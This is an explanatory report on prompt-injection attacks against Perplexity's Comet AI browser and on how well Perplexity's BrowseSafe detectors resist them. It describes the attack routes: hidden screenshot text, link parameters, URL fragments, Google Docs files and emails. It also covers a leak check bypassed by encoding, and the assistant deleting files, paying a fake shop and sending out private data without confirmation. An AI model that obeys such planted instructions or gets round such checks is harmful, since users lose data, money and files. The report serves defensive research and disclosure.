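Brave's next article on the subject, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025), reported that hidden text in a screenshot could also take over Comet's assistant. It blamed the same missing boundary between the user's input and the page's content, so Perplexity had probably not built a general separation between the two by then. The article doesn't return to the earlier flaw, and its attack doesn't show whether a comment on a page could still do what Brave's comment had done in July, because text in an image reaches the model by a different path. Willison (2025) wrote that he could not tell from the article whether the vendors had mitigated the newer flaws either.

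Perplexity's security team published a blog post called *Mitigating Prompt Injection in Comet* on 22 October, the day after Brave's second article. PPC Land quotes the team's admission that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry". This is more candid than Dwyer's statement. It counts against reading his words as a claim about prompt injection in general, but it is compatible with the narrower reading that Perplexity had fixed the one attack Brave reported in July.

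Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that the further disclosures showed an industry-wide problem, not one firm's bad security practices. He credits OpenAI with adopting several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser. He does not say the same of Perplexity, or say whether it ever fixed the flaw that began the series. In late June 2026, ten months after publication, Brave's original article still carried its update, with nothing added about the second report.

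## What other ways into Comet did researchers find in 2025?

In the second half of 2025, security researchers got instructions to Comet's assistant through a screenshot, two different parts of a web address, a Google Docs file and an email. Some of these attacks took private data out of the browser. One deleted users' files, and another led users towards a fake payment page. Perplexity or its bounty platform closed three reports as not applicable, but Perplexity later treated all three as real flaws.

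### Text in a picture

Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack on this feature in their October article, which also covers Fellou. They hid instructions in an image on a web page, in a colour so close to the background that a person would hardly notice them. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked a question, Comet extracted the faint text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The researchers suspect that Comet used optical character recognition, which turns pictures of letters into text, but could not confirm this from outside.

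In the Reddit attack, the instructions were text in the page's code, where a filter could have looked for them. Here the code contained only an image, so a filter on page text could not have found the instructions. Perplexity could have run the same filter on the words extracted from the image and marked those words as untrusted. The marking needs some care because a screenshot arrives as part of the user's own message, even though the user did not write the words in it. Software that simply sorts the prompt into user text and page text could treat the attacker's words as trusted.

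Chaikin and Sahib write that the injected commands made the assistant misuse its browser tools. They don't name any account it opened or data it took, so their finding is stronger evidence of command injection than of data theft.

Brave reported the flaw on 1 October and gave notice of publication on 2 October, the day Perplexity opened Comet to everyone. Brave published on 21 October. The timeline lists no reply from Perplexity, no fix and no retest, whereas Brave had tested Perplexity's repairs twice before publishing the Reddit attack.

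Images may pose a risk even when users don't take screenshots themselves. According to *AgenticBlabbering*, a later study by Guardio, a firm that sells protection against online scams, the assistant takes screenshots by default to look at a page. The researchers recorded the traffic between Comet and Perplexity's servers and saw the browser send the images for analysis. A second tool turned the page's structure into labelled blocks of text. An image with hidden instructions could therefore reach the model during an ordinary task, without the user attaching anything. Neither Brave nor Guardio reports testing faint text this way.

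### A question the user did not ask

A Perplexity link can open a conversation with a question already filled in. The question is included in the link's parameters, the part of a web address that passes extra details to a site. LayerX, an Israeli browser security firm, found that Comet acted on the question as soon as the user clicked such a link or another page silently redirected her to it. The attack, which LayerX called CometJacking, required no malicious text on any page.

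Another parameter set where the assistant looked for answers. When LayerX entered a value that Comet did not recognise, the assistant consulted its memory of the user instead of searching the web. Software should normally reject an unknown value or fall back on the least sensitive option.

LayerX's researchers built two working demonstrations. In one, a link made the assistant copy all the messages in the user's connected email account and send them to the researchers' server. In the other, a link did the same with the user's calendar invitations. LayerX says an attacker might also have been able to send emails in the user's name or search a company's shared drives, but it does not report trying either.

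Perplexity had built some protection against this. In routine tasks, such as summarising a page, the assistant used only the page and not the user's memory, and a check stopped sensitive data from leaving the browser directly. The link got past the first protection through the parameter, and past the second with an instruction to encode the data before sending it. The check apparently recognised private information by its appearance, which a language model can change in countless ways. A rule that nothing from a mailbox may go to a server the user has not approved would have been harder to get around, because it applies whatever form the data takes.

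Separating page text from the user's instructions would not have stopped CometJacking, because the attacker's words arrived in the place reserved for the user's question. Comet needed to check whether the user had written that question. It could have displayed any question that came from an outside link and waited for the user to submit it. Websites have long faced a similar attack, in which a hostile page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. They commonly refuse such requests unless they come from the site's own pages.

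LayerX reported its findings to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". A Perplexity spokesperson gave TIME a different answer, which Perrigo (2025) reported on 7 October in *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*. The spokesperson said that the report had been poorly worded, that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification, that Perplexity had later found the problem independently and patched it, and that nobody had ever exploited it.

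In its second answer, Perplexity conceded that there was something to patch and blamed LayerX for the delay. LayerX does not mention a request for clarification in its account, and an outsider cannot tell who is right without seeing the correspondence. Perplexity is better placed than anyone else to know whether the flaw was exploited, since the conversations ran on its servers, but the spokesperson did not explain how the company had checked. Perrigo wrote that the attack had worked "until recently" but gave no date for the patch, and LayerX does not mention a retest.

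In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet concealed its identity when it visited Amazon's shop, and cited press coverage of CometJacking. Perplexity had said more than three weeks earlier that it had patched the flaw.

### The part of an address that servers never receive

A web address can end with a # sign and some text, called the fragment, which browsers traditionally use to jump to a section of a page. They do not send the fragment to the web server, so neither the site nor anyone inspecting the network traffic can see it. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks, which sells network security, showed in *HashJack* (2025) that several AI browsers did pass the fragment to their assistants, along with the rest of the address.

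An attacker adds instructions after a # sign at the end of a genuine site's address and distributes the link. Help Net Security's *New "HashJack" attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants* lists email, social media and other web pages as ways to do this. The link opens the real site, whose pages are unchanged. When a visitor asks the assistant a question there, the added instructions enter the prompt with the question. A bank cannot tell that someone is using its address this way, and checking that they are on the right site doesn't protect its customers, because the site is genuine.

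Simonovich used demonstration sites to test six scenarios on Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome. Five of the scenarios needed no agentic functions. In these, the assistant told the user to call a false support number, invented news about a share price, gave a dangerous medicine dose, explained how to install malicious software, or presented a fake login link. All three products produced the misleading text. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link. Chrome often turned links into Google searches, which made them less useful to an attacker but left the false information on the screen.

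In the remaining scenario, which worked only in Comet, private data left the browser. A customer on a banking site asked whether she was eligible for a loan. The assistant followed the instructions in the fragment and, in the background, opened an address on the attacker's server that contained her account name, account number, transactions, email address and phone number. Copilot and Gemini did not open addresses by themselves, so the same planted text could only mislead their users.

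The browser makers could have removed the fragment before passing the address to the model. Some web applications store the current view in the fragment, so an assistant would occasionally lose useful context, but it doesn't need the fragment to answer most questions about a page. Restricting background requests would have protected Comet's users even with the fragment in the prompt.

The three companies responded very differently. Microsoft acknowledged the 20 August report the same day, confirmed the problem on 12 September and reported a fix on 27 October, adding that it had looked for similar variants. A Google engineer reproduced the behaviour within two days, but Google rated it low severity and did not consider it a vulnerability. When Simonovich sent it to the programme Google had recommended for Gemini, Google answered "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". The issue was still open when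 he published on 25 November.

Google's decision is easier to understand for a chatbot than it would be for Comet. Gemini could not send data anywhere, so Google may have seen the false answers as a content problem rather than a security problem. That would be a narrow view, because someone who takes the wrong dose on the advice of an assistant beside a trusted pharmacy page can still be harmed.

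Perplexity had the most serious form of the flaw and took the longest to fix it. Simonovich first reported it on 30 July. When he could not reach the company, he opened a case on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, on 14 August. Bugcrowd closed it five days later because it saw no security impact. After he supplied further scenarios on 21 August, Bugcrowd reopened the case and marked the attack as reproducible. Nothing more happened until 10 October, when Perplexity admitted it had mishandled the report and rated the flaw critical. It reported a fix on 27 October, though testing was incomplete, and applied the final one on 18 November, 111 days after the first report.

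Anyone could install Comet for the last 47 of those days. Simonovich waited until a week after the final fix to publish, so until then an attacker would have had to find the flaw independently. He does not say in his timeline who tested the final version.

HashJack failed against Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas. Simonovich does not explain why. The two products may not have passed the URL fragment to their models, or the models may have ignored it. He tested a summer version of Comet, and OpenAI did not release Atlas until October, so the comparison is not quite even.

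### When the assistant falls for an ordinary scam

In August 2025, Guardio published *Scamlexity*, which presents its three tests of Comet as evidence that the browser was unsafe, but only one of the tests was a prompt injection.

For the first test, the researchers built a fake Walmart shop with an AI website builder. They opened it in Comet, as if they had followed a misleading advertisement, and told the assistant to buy an Apple Watch. Despite several signs that the shop was not Walmart, the assistant put a watch in the basket, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser and completed the order without asking for confirmation. Google Safe Browsing, the list of dangerous sites that Comet uses to warn its users, did not block the shop.

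In other runs, the assistant treated the shop as suspicious and refused, or asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio doesn't say how many times it ran the test or how often each result occurred. The fake-shop test therefore shows that Comet could pay a fraudster without confirmation, but not how likely a user was to lose money.

The user told the assistant to buy, and it did so on the wrong site, which contained no hidden instructions. A browser that perfectly separated the user's words from the page's would have made the same purchase, and a detector for injected instructions would have found nothing to flag. Checking the site's address and age, or asking the user to confirm before payment, could have helped. Confirmation has limits here, though, because the user had come to the shop herself and presumably trusted it.

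The phishing test is closer to the boundary of prompt injection. Guardio sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo. It linked to a real phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. The assistant listed the message as a task from the bank, opened the link without checking it, then prompted the user to enter her login details and helped her with the form. The email did contain a request, but it was the kind fraudsters write for people, and the assistant's mistake was believing the sender.

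Comet made this old trick more effective because the user never saw the sender's address or the link, which could have warned her. She saw only a login page that her own assistant had opened, and she had reason to assume that it had done some checking.

In the third test, the user received a message that appeared to come from her doctor's office, with a link to blood test results, and asked the assistant to deal with it. The link led to a CAPTCHA, where the assistant should have stopped and called the user. But the researchers had added text to the page, invisible to her, telling the assistant that it could solve this CAPTCHA itself by pressing a button. The assistant pressed the button, and the browser downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but a criminal could have supplied malware. Guardio named the attack PromptFix, after ClickFix, a scam that uses fake CAPTCHAs to make people run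 harmful code on their computers.

The Hacker News (2025) described PromptFix as a new technique. Its use of a download did differ from the earlier attacks on Comet, but the fake CAPTCHA was not new to Perplexity, because Trail of Bits had used one to steal email in the April audit, four months earlier. Perplexity may have blocked that version, but the assistant still followed a page's instructions for passing a security check. Guardio argues that its text worked by appealing to the model's aim of helping the user, not by tricking it into obedience. The difference matters little for the browser's defences, since in both cases the assistant acts on text that an attacker wrote.

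Guardio says the same method could have made the assistant send emails or share files, but it demonstrated only the download. In its account, Guardio doesn't mention a report to Perplexity, a reply, or a retest of the three attacks. In the later study, Guardio found that Comet refused crude phishing pages but submitted the user's login details to a more polished one.

### Documents and emails from other people

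ActiveFence, a firm that tests AI products for safety, began by hiding text on its own page. *Perplexing* (2025) describes how, when the user asked for a summary, the assistant displayed a false notice that she had reached her usage limit and needed to upgrade. The notice linked to an imitation of Perplexity's payment page. Comet showed real notices of this kind, so the user had little reason to doubt the false one.

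In this attack, the user herself would have sent the data out by entering her card details. Limits on the assistant's own requests would have stopped the leak in HashJack, but they don't stop a person from clicking a link. The vendor has to control what the assistant may display, for example by not letting it turn an address from untrusted content into a link that looks like part of the product.

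The researchers considered their own page impractical because a victim would have to visit it and ask about it. They then moved the hidden text into a Google Docs file. People regularly open documents from colleagues and ask for summaries, and they have little reason to distrust Google's site. The assistant read the hidden text, and the false notice appeared again.

Early attempts failed, and in many cases Comet's assistant recognised the planted instructions and refused to summarise the page at all. ActiveFence objects that this also fails the user, who still has no summary. An attacker who only wanted to stop the assistant from summarising a document would have succeeded. Removing the planted text and summarising the rest would serve the user better, if the browser can tell the two apart.

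The same hidden text also produced different results in different conversations. The team thought Comet might have switched between models, moved free users to a smaller one or reused stored answers, but could not tell which. If the vendor changed models without telling users, the protection would have changed too.

ActiveFence submitted its finding to Perplexity's bounty programme on 16 September, and Perplexity marked it "non-applicable" nine days later. ActiveFence published the finding on 6 October. Three days later, Perplexity reclassified the report as an injection of formatted text and raised its severity. ActiveFence then took the article down for four days to give Perplexity time to fix the problem. In the republished version, ActiveFence says it is working with Perplexity to make sure the problem is fully resolved, so it is unclear whether the fix was complete at that point.

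In December, the AI security firm Straiker demonstrated an attack that caused damage without moving any data out of the user's accounts. In *From Inbox to Wipeout*, Rousseau (2025) described a user who had connected Gmail and Google Drive to Comet and asked the assistant to check her email and complete her recent organisation tasks. The attacker had emailed her what looked like a colleague's request to tidy a shared drive. The assistant treated the email as one of her tasks and moved her files to the bin without asking for confirmation.

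The user told the assistant to find tasks in her email and carry them out, so it had to take some instructions from emails, which makes the usual line between instructions and content hard to draw. An independent check of each action against her request might also have approved the deletions, since tidying a drive is an organisation task. The browser could have checked whether the sender was someone she works with or, as Rousseau recommends, asked her to approve each destructive action. Google Drive normally lets users restore files from the bin, but the loss could go unnoticed for some time, especially in shared folders.

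Straiker calls the attack "zero-click" because the user doesn't follow a link, but the user does have to give the assistant a broad request. Rousseau found that the assistant was less likely to object when the instructions read like routine office work. Her article doesn't include success rates, a response from Perplexity or a later test.

### Three reports that Perplexity turned away

Perplexity first responded to CometJacking, HashJack and ActiveFence's hidden text in the same way, and according to the public record, it reversed its position on all three between 7 and 10 October.

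LayerX and ActiveFence had both published their findings at the start of that month, and the publicity probably sped up the change. It can't fully explain it, though, because HashJack had not yet been made public. Perplexity may have reviewed reports it had already closed, which would fit what its spokesperson told TIME, that the company was working to prevent such miscommunication.

LayerX may well have worded its report poorly, but that is a less convincing explanation for why Perplexity missed the problem, since two other teams received practically the same answer in the same period. Injection reports may also be hard for a bounty reviewer to judge, because the harm depends on which accounts the user has connected. Simonovich's HashJack case was reopened only after he supplied more scenarios. But nobody acted on it for seven weeks after someone had reproduced the problem, and that delay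 had nothing to do with the report's wording.

By contrast, Perplexity had acknowledged Brave's July report in two days, perhaps because the impact of a stolen Perplexity account was hard to doubt.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out an attack by the security firm SquareX that depended on a malicious browser extension. Perplexity called it "fake security research" in a reply to SecurityWeek.

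| Case | Where the instructions entered | What left the browser, and how | Perplexity's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Faint text in an image that the user captured | No data named; the assistant misused its browser tools | None in Brave's timeline | No fix or retest reported |
| CometJacking | Parameters of a link | Emails and calendar entries, encoded and sent to an outside server | "Not Applicable", then said it had found the flaw itself | Patched, according to Perplexity; no outside retest reported |
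| HashJack | Text after the # sign in an address | Account details, inside the address of a background request | Closed by Bugcrowd, then rated critical by Perplexity | Final fix on 18 November; tester not named |
| False upgrade notice | Hidden text on a page or in a Google Docs file | Card details, if the user followed the link and typed them in | "Non-applicable", then higher severity | Repairs under way in October; no retest reported |
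| Fake CAPTCHA | Hidden text on a page | Nothing; a file came in | None in Guardio's account | No fix or retest reported |
| Drive deletion | Ordinary text of an email | Nothing; files went to the bin | None in Rousseau's account | No fix or retest reported |
| Fake shop | None; plain fraud | Address and card details, through the checkout form | None in Guardio's account | No fix or retest reported |
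| Phishing email | None; plain fraud | Login details, in a form on a phishing page | None in Guardio's account | No fix or retest reported |

A filter that checked a web page's text for suspicious instructions might have caught the fake CAPTCHA and ActiveFence's own page. It would have missed the faint text in the image and the words in the two kinds of link, because none of these were part of the page's text. To cover all of these attacks, Perplexity would have to check everything that enters the prompt, including any new inputs that come with new features.

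Checks on what the assistant does depend less on how an attack gets in. A rule against sending private data to unapproved servers would have stopped the leaks in both CometJacking and HashJack. It would not have prevented the deletion of files in Google Drive or the order from the fake shop. For those, the browser needed to ask the user before deleting or paying.

Perplexity soon extended its defenses beyond page text. According to Evoke Security (2025), the detectors the company has described look for instructions in images and for invisible text on the page. Attacks through links are simpler to fix, because the browser can discard a URL fragment, or show the user a question that came with a link, before the model reads either.

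## How well do Perplexity's own defences work?

Perplexity's defences stop most of the injections its researchers have collected, but they don't reliably stop an attacker who can keep trying. The best evidence comes from the company's own *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which put Perplexity's newest detector in front of a small AI agent that had none of Comet's other safeguards. An automated attacker that revised each failed attempt reached its goal in 84% of the test tasks, compared with 94% without the detector.

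### The four layers of October 2025

Perplexity first publicly described its defences on 22 October 2025, in the blog post where it called injection an unsolved problem. Evoke Security summarises them as four layers: detectors that look for planted instructions, reminders in the prompt that keep the model to the user's request, user confirmation before sensitive actions, and notices to the user when something looks suspicious.

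A detector can block a hostile page before the assistant acts on it, but only if it recognises signs of an attack. Guardio's fake shop and the routine-sounding email in Straiker's test would have contained few such signs.

The reminders add almost no delay and apply however an attack gets in. But they are only more text alongside the attacker's, and in the April 2025 audit Comet's assistant often obeyed forged system instructions. In CometJacking, the attacker's words arrived as the user's question, so a reminder to follow the user would have helped the attacker.

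User confirmation can work even when the model has been fooled. Evoke Security says that sending an email, changing the calendar and placing an order, for example, need the user's approval. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* also lists logging in. These rules would have covered the payment to the fake shop and the login in Brave's Reddit attack.

Neither list mentions opening a web address, which is how HashJack sent data out, or deleting files, which Comet did without asking in Straiker's test. The lists only give examples, so they may be incomplete. Confirmation also works best if ordinary software, rather than the model, decides which actions need it, because a payload can persuade a model that an action is harmless.

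The notices depend on the detector, so they can't warn anyone about an attack it missed. They are still useful after a successful block, because they explain why the user's summary is missing. An attacker can also imitate them, as ActiveFence did with its false upgrade message, so genuine warnings are safer in a part of the browser window where the assistant cannot write.

### What BrowseSafe checks, and when

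A month after the post, Perplexity published a detector that anyone can download. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) trained it to detect whether a web page's HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page, contains instructions meant to manipulate an AI agent. Four of the six authors work at Perplexity, including Kyle Polley, the security lead who endorsed the April audit. The other two are at Purdue University.

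Prompt injections are hard to detect because ordinary pages are also full of commands. Shops tell visitors to enter a code at checkout, and payment reminders include lines like "ignore this email if you have already paid." The detector has to distinguish these from commands meant for the assistant.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by training it further on examples of this one task. The model has about 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but because it is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token. It therefore runs nearly as fast as a much smaller model.

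Perplexity's system decides what to scan based on which tool fetched it. The assistant's tools carry a flag if they return content that may be untrusted, such as web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files. A tool that only does calculations usually has no flag. When a flagged tool returns something, the system removes any AI-written summary and passes the raw content to the detector, because the summary might omit the payload or already be distorted by it.

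This rule covers routes that a filter on web pages would miss. The Google Docs file in ActiveFence's attack and the email in Straiker's would both have gone to the detector. But the rule applies only to the output of tools, so the detector would probably never have checked the question that CometJacking placed in a link.

Perplexity told the press that BrowseSafe always scans raw output before the agent can use it, according to TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing*. The research paper by Zhang and colleagues is less definite. It says that the detector runs in parallel with the agent's planning, so that the user doesn't notice the delay, and that the system examines the tool's flag before allowing the next step. This most likely means that the model may start planning before the verdict arrives but cannot act on its plan until then. However, the paper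 doesn't explicitly say that the next action waits, and if the action doesn't wait, the browser could send a quick request before the detector flags the attack.

After an alarm, the system replaces the tool's output with a placeholder explaining that it blocked the content. The agent can then tell the user and try something else. The placeholder doesn't repeat the planted text, because the agent might still obey it and an attacker could use it to improve the next attempt.

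The system cuts long pages into chunks and checks them in parallel, which keeps the delay short. If the detector flags one chunk, the system blocks the whole page. This favours safety but makes false alarms more likely on long pages. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors on different chunks were independent, the system would block almost 10% of harmless ten-chunk pages. The detector also classifies each chunk separately, and Zhang and colleagues leave whole-page checks to future research.

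Perplexity's design passes uncertain cases to slower, more capable models. *How BrowseSafe detects prompt injection threats in AI browser agents* names GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as examples. Perplexity can also use the uncertain cases to train later versions of the detector.

### How the researchers built the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues made BrowseSafe-Bench, a set of 14,719 web pages, to train and test the detector. They began with 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a browser agent with millions of users. They took text from real sites and used software to wrap it in newly generated HTML in eight styles. They added the payloads to about half the pages. They put some in parts of the code that a browser doesn't display. For others, a language model rewrote a visible passage so that the attack fitted the subject of the page.

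Only 7,297 of the pages in the set contain an attack, and the researchers generated those attacks themselves, so TechDefused is wrong to describe the set as more than 14,000 real-world attack scenarios. The set shows how well a detector finds the kinds of injection the researchers thought of.

The researchers also added distractors to pages both with and without attacks. A distractor is harmless material that resembles an injection, such as a hidden form field or a description for blind users. Without distractors, a detector could learn to treat any page with hidden text as hostile, which would score well on the test but fail on the real web.

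Distractors made detection harder. Across all the models Zhang and colleagues tested, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of attacks a detector catches and the share of harmless pages it lets through) fell from about 90% on pages without distractors to about 81% on pages with three. Adding more made little further difference. The 90% rests on only 44 pages, and both figures are averages of more than 20 model configurations, so they don't show how much accuracy BrowseSafe itself lost. It may have lost less, since its training data included pages with distractors.

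The BrowseSafe paper also reports how the detector performed on kinds of example that had been left out of its training data. Its F1 score was 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, above the baseline of 0.905, but fell to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and to 0.788 when the payloads were in unfamiliar places on the page.

The last result matters most for Comet, because in 2025 outsiders kept finding new places to hide instructions. Brave's screenshot attack hid them in an image, and the 2025 version of BrowseSafe does not handle images.

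### F1 is not a detection rate

BrowseSafe's headline result is an F1 score of 0.904. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reported it as a detection rate of 91%, and gave rates of 85% for GPT-5 and 35% for Meta's small detector PromptGuard-2. All three figures are F1 scores, and each is higher than the share of attacks the model caught.

That share is called recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

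F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BrowseSafe's F1 score is 2 × 0.978 × 0.841 / (0.978 + 0.841), or 0.904. It detected 84% of attacks (its recall) and missed about one in six.

The table below gives Zhang and colleagues' results for four of the detectors. The last column is calculated from each detector's recall and balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless pages flagged |
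|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 97.8% | 84.1% | 0.904 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 93.0% | 79.2% | 0.855 | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 76.0% | 86.6% | 0.810 | 27% |
| PromptGuard-2, smaller version | 97.5% | 21.3% | 0.350 | under 1% |

PromptGuard-2 caught about a fifth of the attacks. Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, caught more attacks than BrowseSafe but had a much lower F1 score. It flagged pages so readily that it also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones, which would make a browser almost unusable.

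BrowseSafe was also faster than the larger models, with a median of less than a second per check, compared with about two seconds for GPT-5 and 23 to 36 seconds for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 refused to judge 419 to 669 of the 3,680 test pages, depending on its settings, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm.

BrowseSafe had the advantage of training on 11,039 pages from the same benchmark, while the general models had only a written policy to follow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training. The comparison therefore shows that training on this task improves detection, and that a fast model can be good enough for it. It gives little evidence about whether Perplexity's detector is better than one a larger laboratory might train for its own browser.

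### Ten hostile pages in ten thousand

BrowseSafe has a recall of 84.1%, so if Comet's users opened ten pages containing an injection, it would catch about eight and miss about two.

The detector flagged 1.7% of the harmless pages in the benchmark. At that rate, it would flag about 170 of the 9,990 harmless pages in this example. Its precision of 97.8% would imply fewer than one false alarm for every eight correct ones, but precision depends on how common hostile pages are. Half of the benchmark's pages were hostile, compared with one in a thousand here.

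| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless pages | 170 | 9,820 | 9,990 |
| All pages | 178 | 9,822 | 10,000 |

Only one alarm in 22 (about 5%) is correct here, compared with 98% in the benchmark, although the detector's ability to recognise an attack has not changed.

Zhang and colleagues say they set the detector to flag 1% of harmless pages, which would give 100 false alarms instead of 170. Their published precision and balanced accuracy both imply a rate closer to 2%. They also suggest that a system that recovers well from false alarms could accept a rate of 5% or even 10% to catch more attacks. At 5%, Comet would block about 500 of the 10,000 pages by mistake.

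Perplexity has since published figures consistent with this. Chen and colleagues collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own injection classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them. The researchers added some 550,000 pages that matched simple text patterns, removed duplicates, and had three large models vote on whether each page contained an instruction trying to redirect an agent. The vote identified such instructions on only 58,036 pages. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, no more than about 11% of its alarms would have been correct.

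This check is rough because the classifier may not be BrowseSafe, the vote may have been stricter than the classifier, and the agent may not have blocked every flagged page. But it supports the example's main lesson that most alarms on the real web are false, even from a good detector.

### The outside test

Lasso Security, a firm that sells protection for AI systems, got 36% of the attacks it tried past the detector, according to *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* (Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa, 2025). The article includes no reply from Perplexity.

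Lasso tested BrowseSafe on its own, outside Comet, and counted an attack as successful when the detector marked it safe. In the browser, the attack would still have had to make the assistant follow its instructions and get past any confirmation step. The figure also depends on which attacks Lasso chose, so neither it nor Perplexity's 16% is a general failure rate.

Lasso wrote that, by Perplexity's own benchmarks, none of its attacks should have succeeded. That overstates what Perplexity had claimed, because a recall of 84% means that some attacks get through. Lasso did show that the detector missed more than twice as many attacks in a set its makers had not designed. Zhang and colleagues themselves also found that BrowseSafe does worse on things missing from its training data.

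The two firms also disagree about what Perplexity had promised. Lasso quotes the release announcement, which told developers that there was "no need to build safety rails from scratch". Or Oxenberg, one of the testers, warned in TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* (2026) that developers who trust a single security model often skip testing and monitoring. But Perplexity also called BrowseSafe "one layer in a broader defence approach" at release, as TechDefused reported, and the research paper presents it as a component of a larger system. Lasso's criticism of the announcement is fair, and a hurried developer is more likely to read the announcement than the paper.

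### What Perplexity has published since

In January 2026 the American standards agency NIST asked for advice on securing AI agents to inform voluntary guidelines (NIST, 2026). In its response, Perplexity again recommended layers of defence, beginning with the input and the model. It also recommended sandboxed execution, which confines the agent to an environment where it can do limited damage, and deterministic policy enforcement for actions with serious consequences.

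Deterministic enforcement means that ordinary software applies a fixed rule, such as keeping the assistant out of the mailbox during a summary, whatever instructions a payload contains. But the response is a recommendation to a government agency and does not describe what Comet does for private users.

Perplexity also told NIST that the field lacked benchmarks with adaptive attackers, who change their approach when an attempt fails. Chen and colleagues published such a benchmark in October 2026, along with a new data set and two new detectors. Zhang, Polley and others who wrote the first paper also contributed.

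The new data set improves on the old one in two ways. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, and the two pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't score well by learning which topics or layouts go with attacks. It also uses injections from live websites in 32,187 of the pairs. The researchers kept the wording of these injections and rewrote the rest of each page to protect people's privacy.

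The live injections come from pages that Perplexity's classifier flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns. An attack that escaped both could not be included, so a detector can do well on the benchmark and still miss the attacks that Perplexity misses.

The two new BrowseSafe-Guard detectors have 0.8 billion parameters each, far fewer than BrowseSafe. One reads a page's text and the other reads a screenshot. On HTML, the text detector had an F1 score of 0.983 and flagged 1.35% of harmless pages. On two simplified formats that agents often read instead, Markdown and the accessibility tree (a structured outline made for screen readers), it scored about 0.93 and flagged between 6% and 7% of harmless pages. The best general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored between 0.91 and 0.92 and flagged about 14% or 15%.

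The screenshot detector, which addresses the gap Brave had exposed a year earlier, scored 0.933 and raised false alarms on 6% of harmless pages. However, the researchers included only injections that another model could find in the screenshot, so the score may not hold for text as faint as Brave's.

Chen and colleagues don't include the 2025 BrowseSafe model in their results, so the gain over it is unknown.

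### Recognising an attack and resisting it

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same hostile pages twice, once asking whether the page contained an attack and once assigning an ordinary task. In 74% of cases where a model followed the injection during the task, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the separate test.

This is a good argument for a separate detector. It also suggests a limit to Perplexity's reminders in the prompt, since a model that can spot an attack may still follow it while working on something else. The researchers counted even a partial move towards the attacker's instruction as following it, and they had told the agents not to pause for confirmation, so the rates in an actual browser may be lower.

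The choice of model in Comet affects users' protection in ways they can't easily judge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the injection but then followed it on about 20% of the pages, compared with 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the automated attacker could revise its attempts, it succeeded in 31% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 65% against GPT-5.5. The reversal may be partly because this second test counted only attacks that fully reached their goal.

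### An attacker who keeps trying

The adaptive test used 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each. Without revision, the injections found on live websites succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. After revision, the attacker succeeded in more than 78% of tasks against five of the seven models.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with the detector BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page first.

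| | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded at the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked about 95% of the original hostile pages, which is good protection against injections as they currently appear on websites, but it mostly only delayed a persistent attacker. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded, 848 were on pages the detector had let through.

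The user paid for this protection with about one failed task in 15, because the detector blocked 7% of harmless pages.

The attacker in the test had a clear advantage because it learned from the agent's response after every failure. Someone who plants a payload on a public page can't see how readers' assistants respond. But they can install Comet and practise on their own copy, or download the 2025 BrowseSafe model and test payloads against it in private. Publishing the model lets both criminals and outside researchers such as Lasso find its weaknesses.

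A confirmation step, which the small agent also lacked, might have stopped some of the attacks that changed things such as the user's files or messages. The detector reduced the success rate of these attacks from 82% to 67%. Other attacks only aimed to change the assistant's answer, for example by inserting false information, and 91% of those still succeeded. A confirmation step would not help against them, because the assistant takes no action that the user could refuse.

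## How did Opera and Fellou respond to reports of injection?

Opera fixed an injection flaw in Neon less than 11 hours after its staff noticed Brave's report, which Brave had sent more than five days earlier. Fellou appears never to have answered the reports it received. Brave told the company in August 2025 that a web page could take over its assistant, and LayerX reported a similar problem in October, but neither firm records a reply.

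### The text nobody could see

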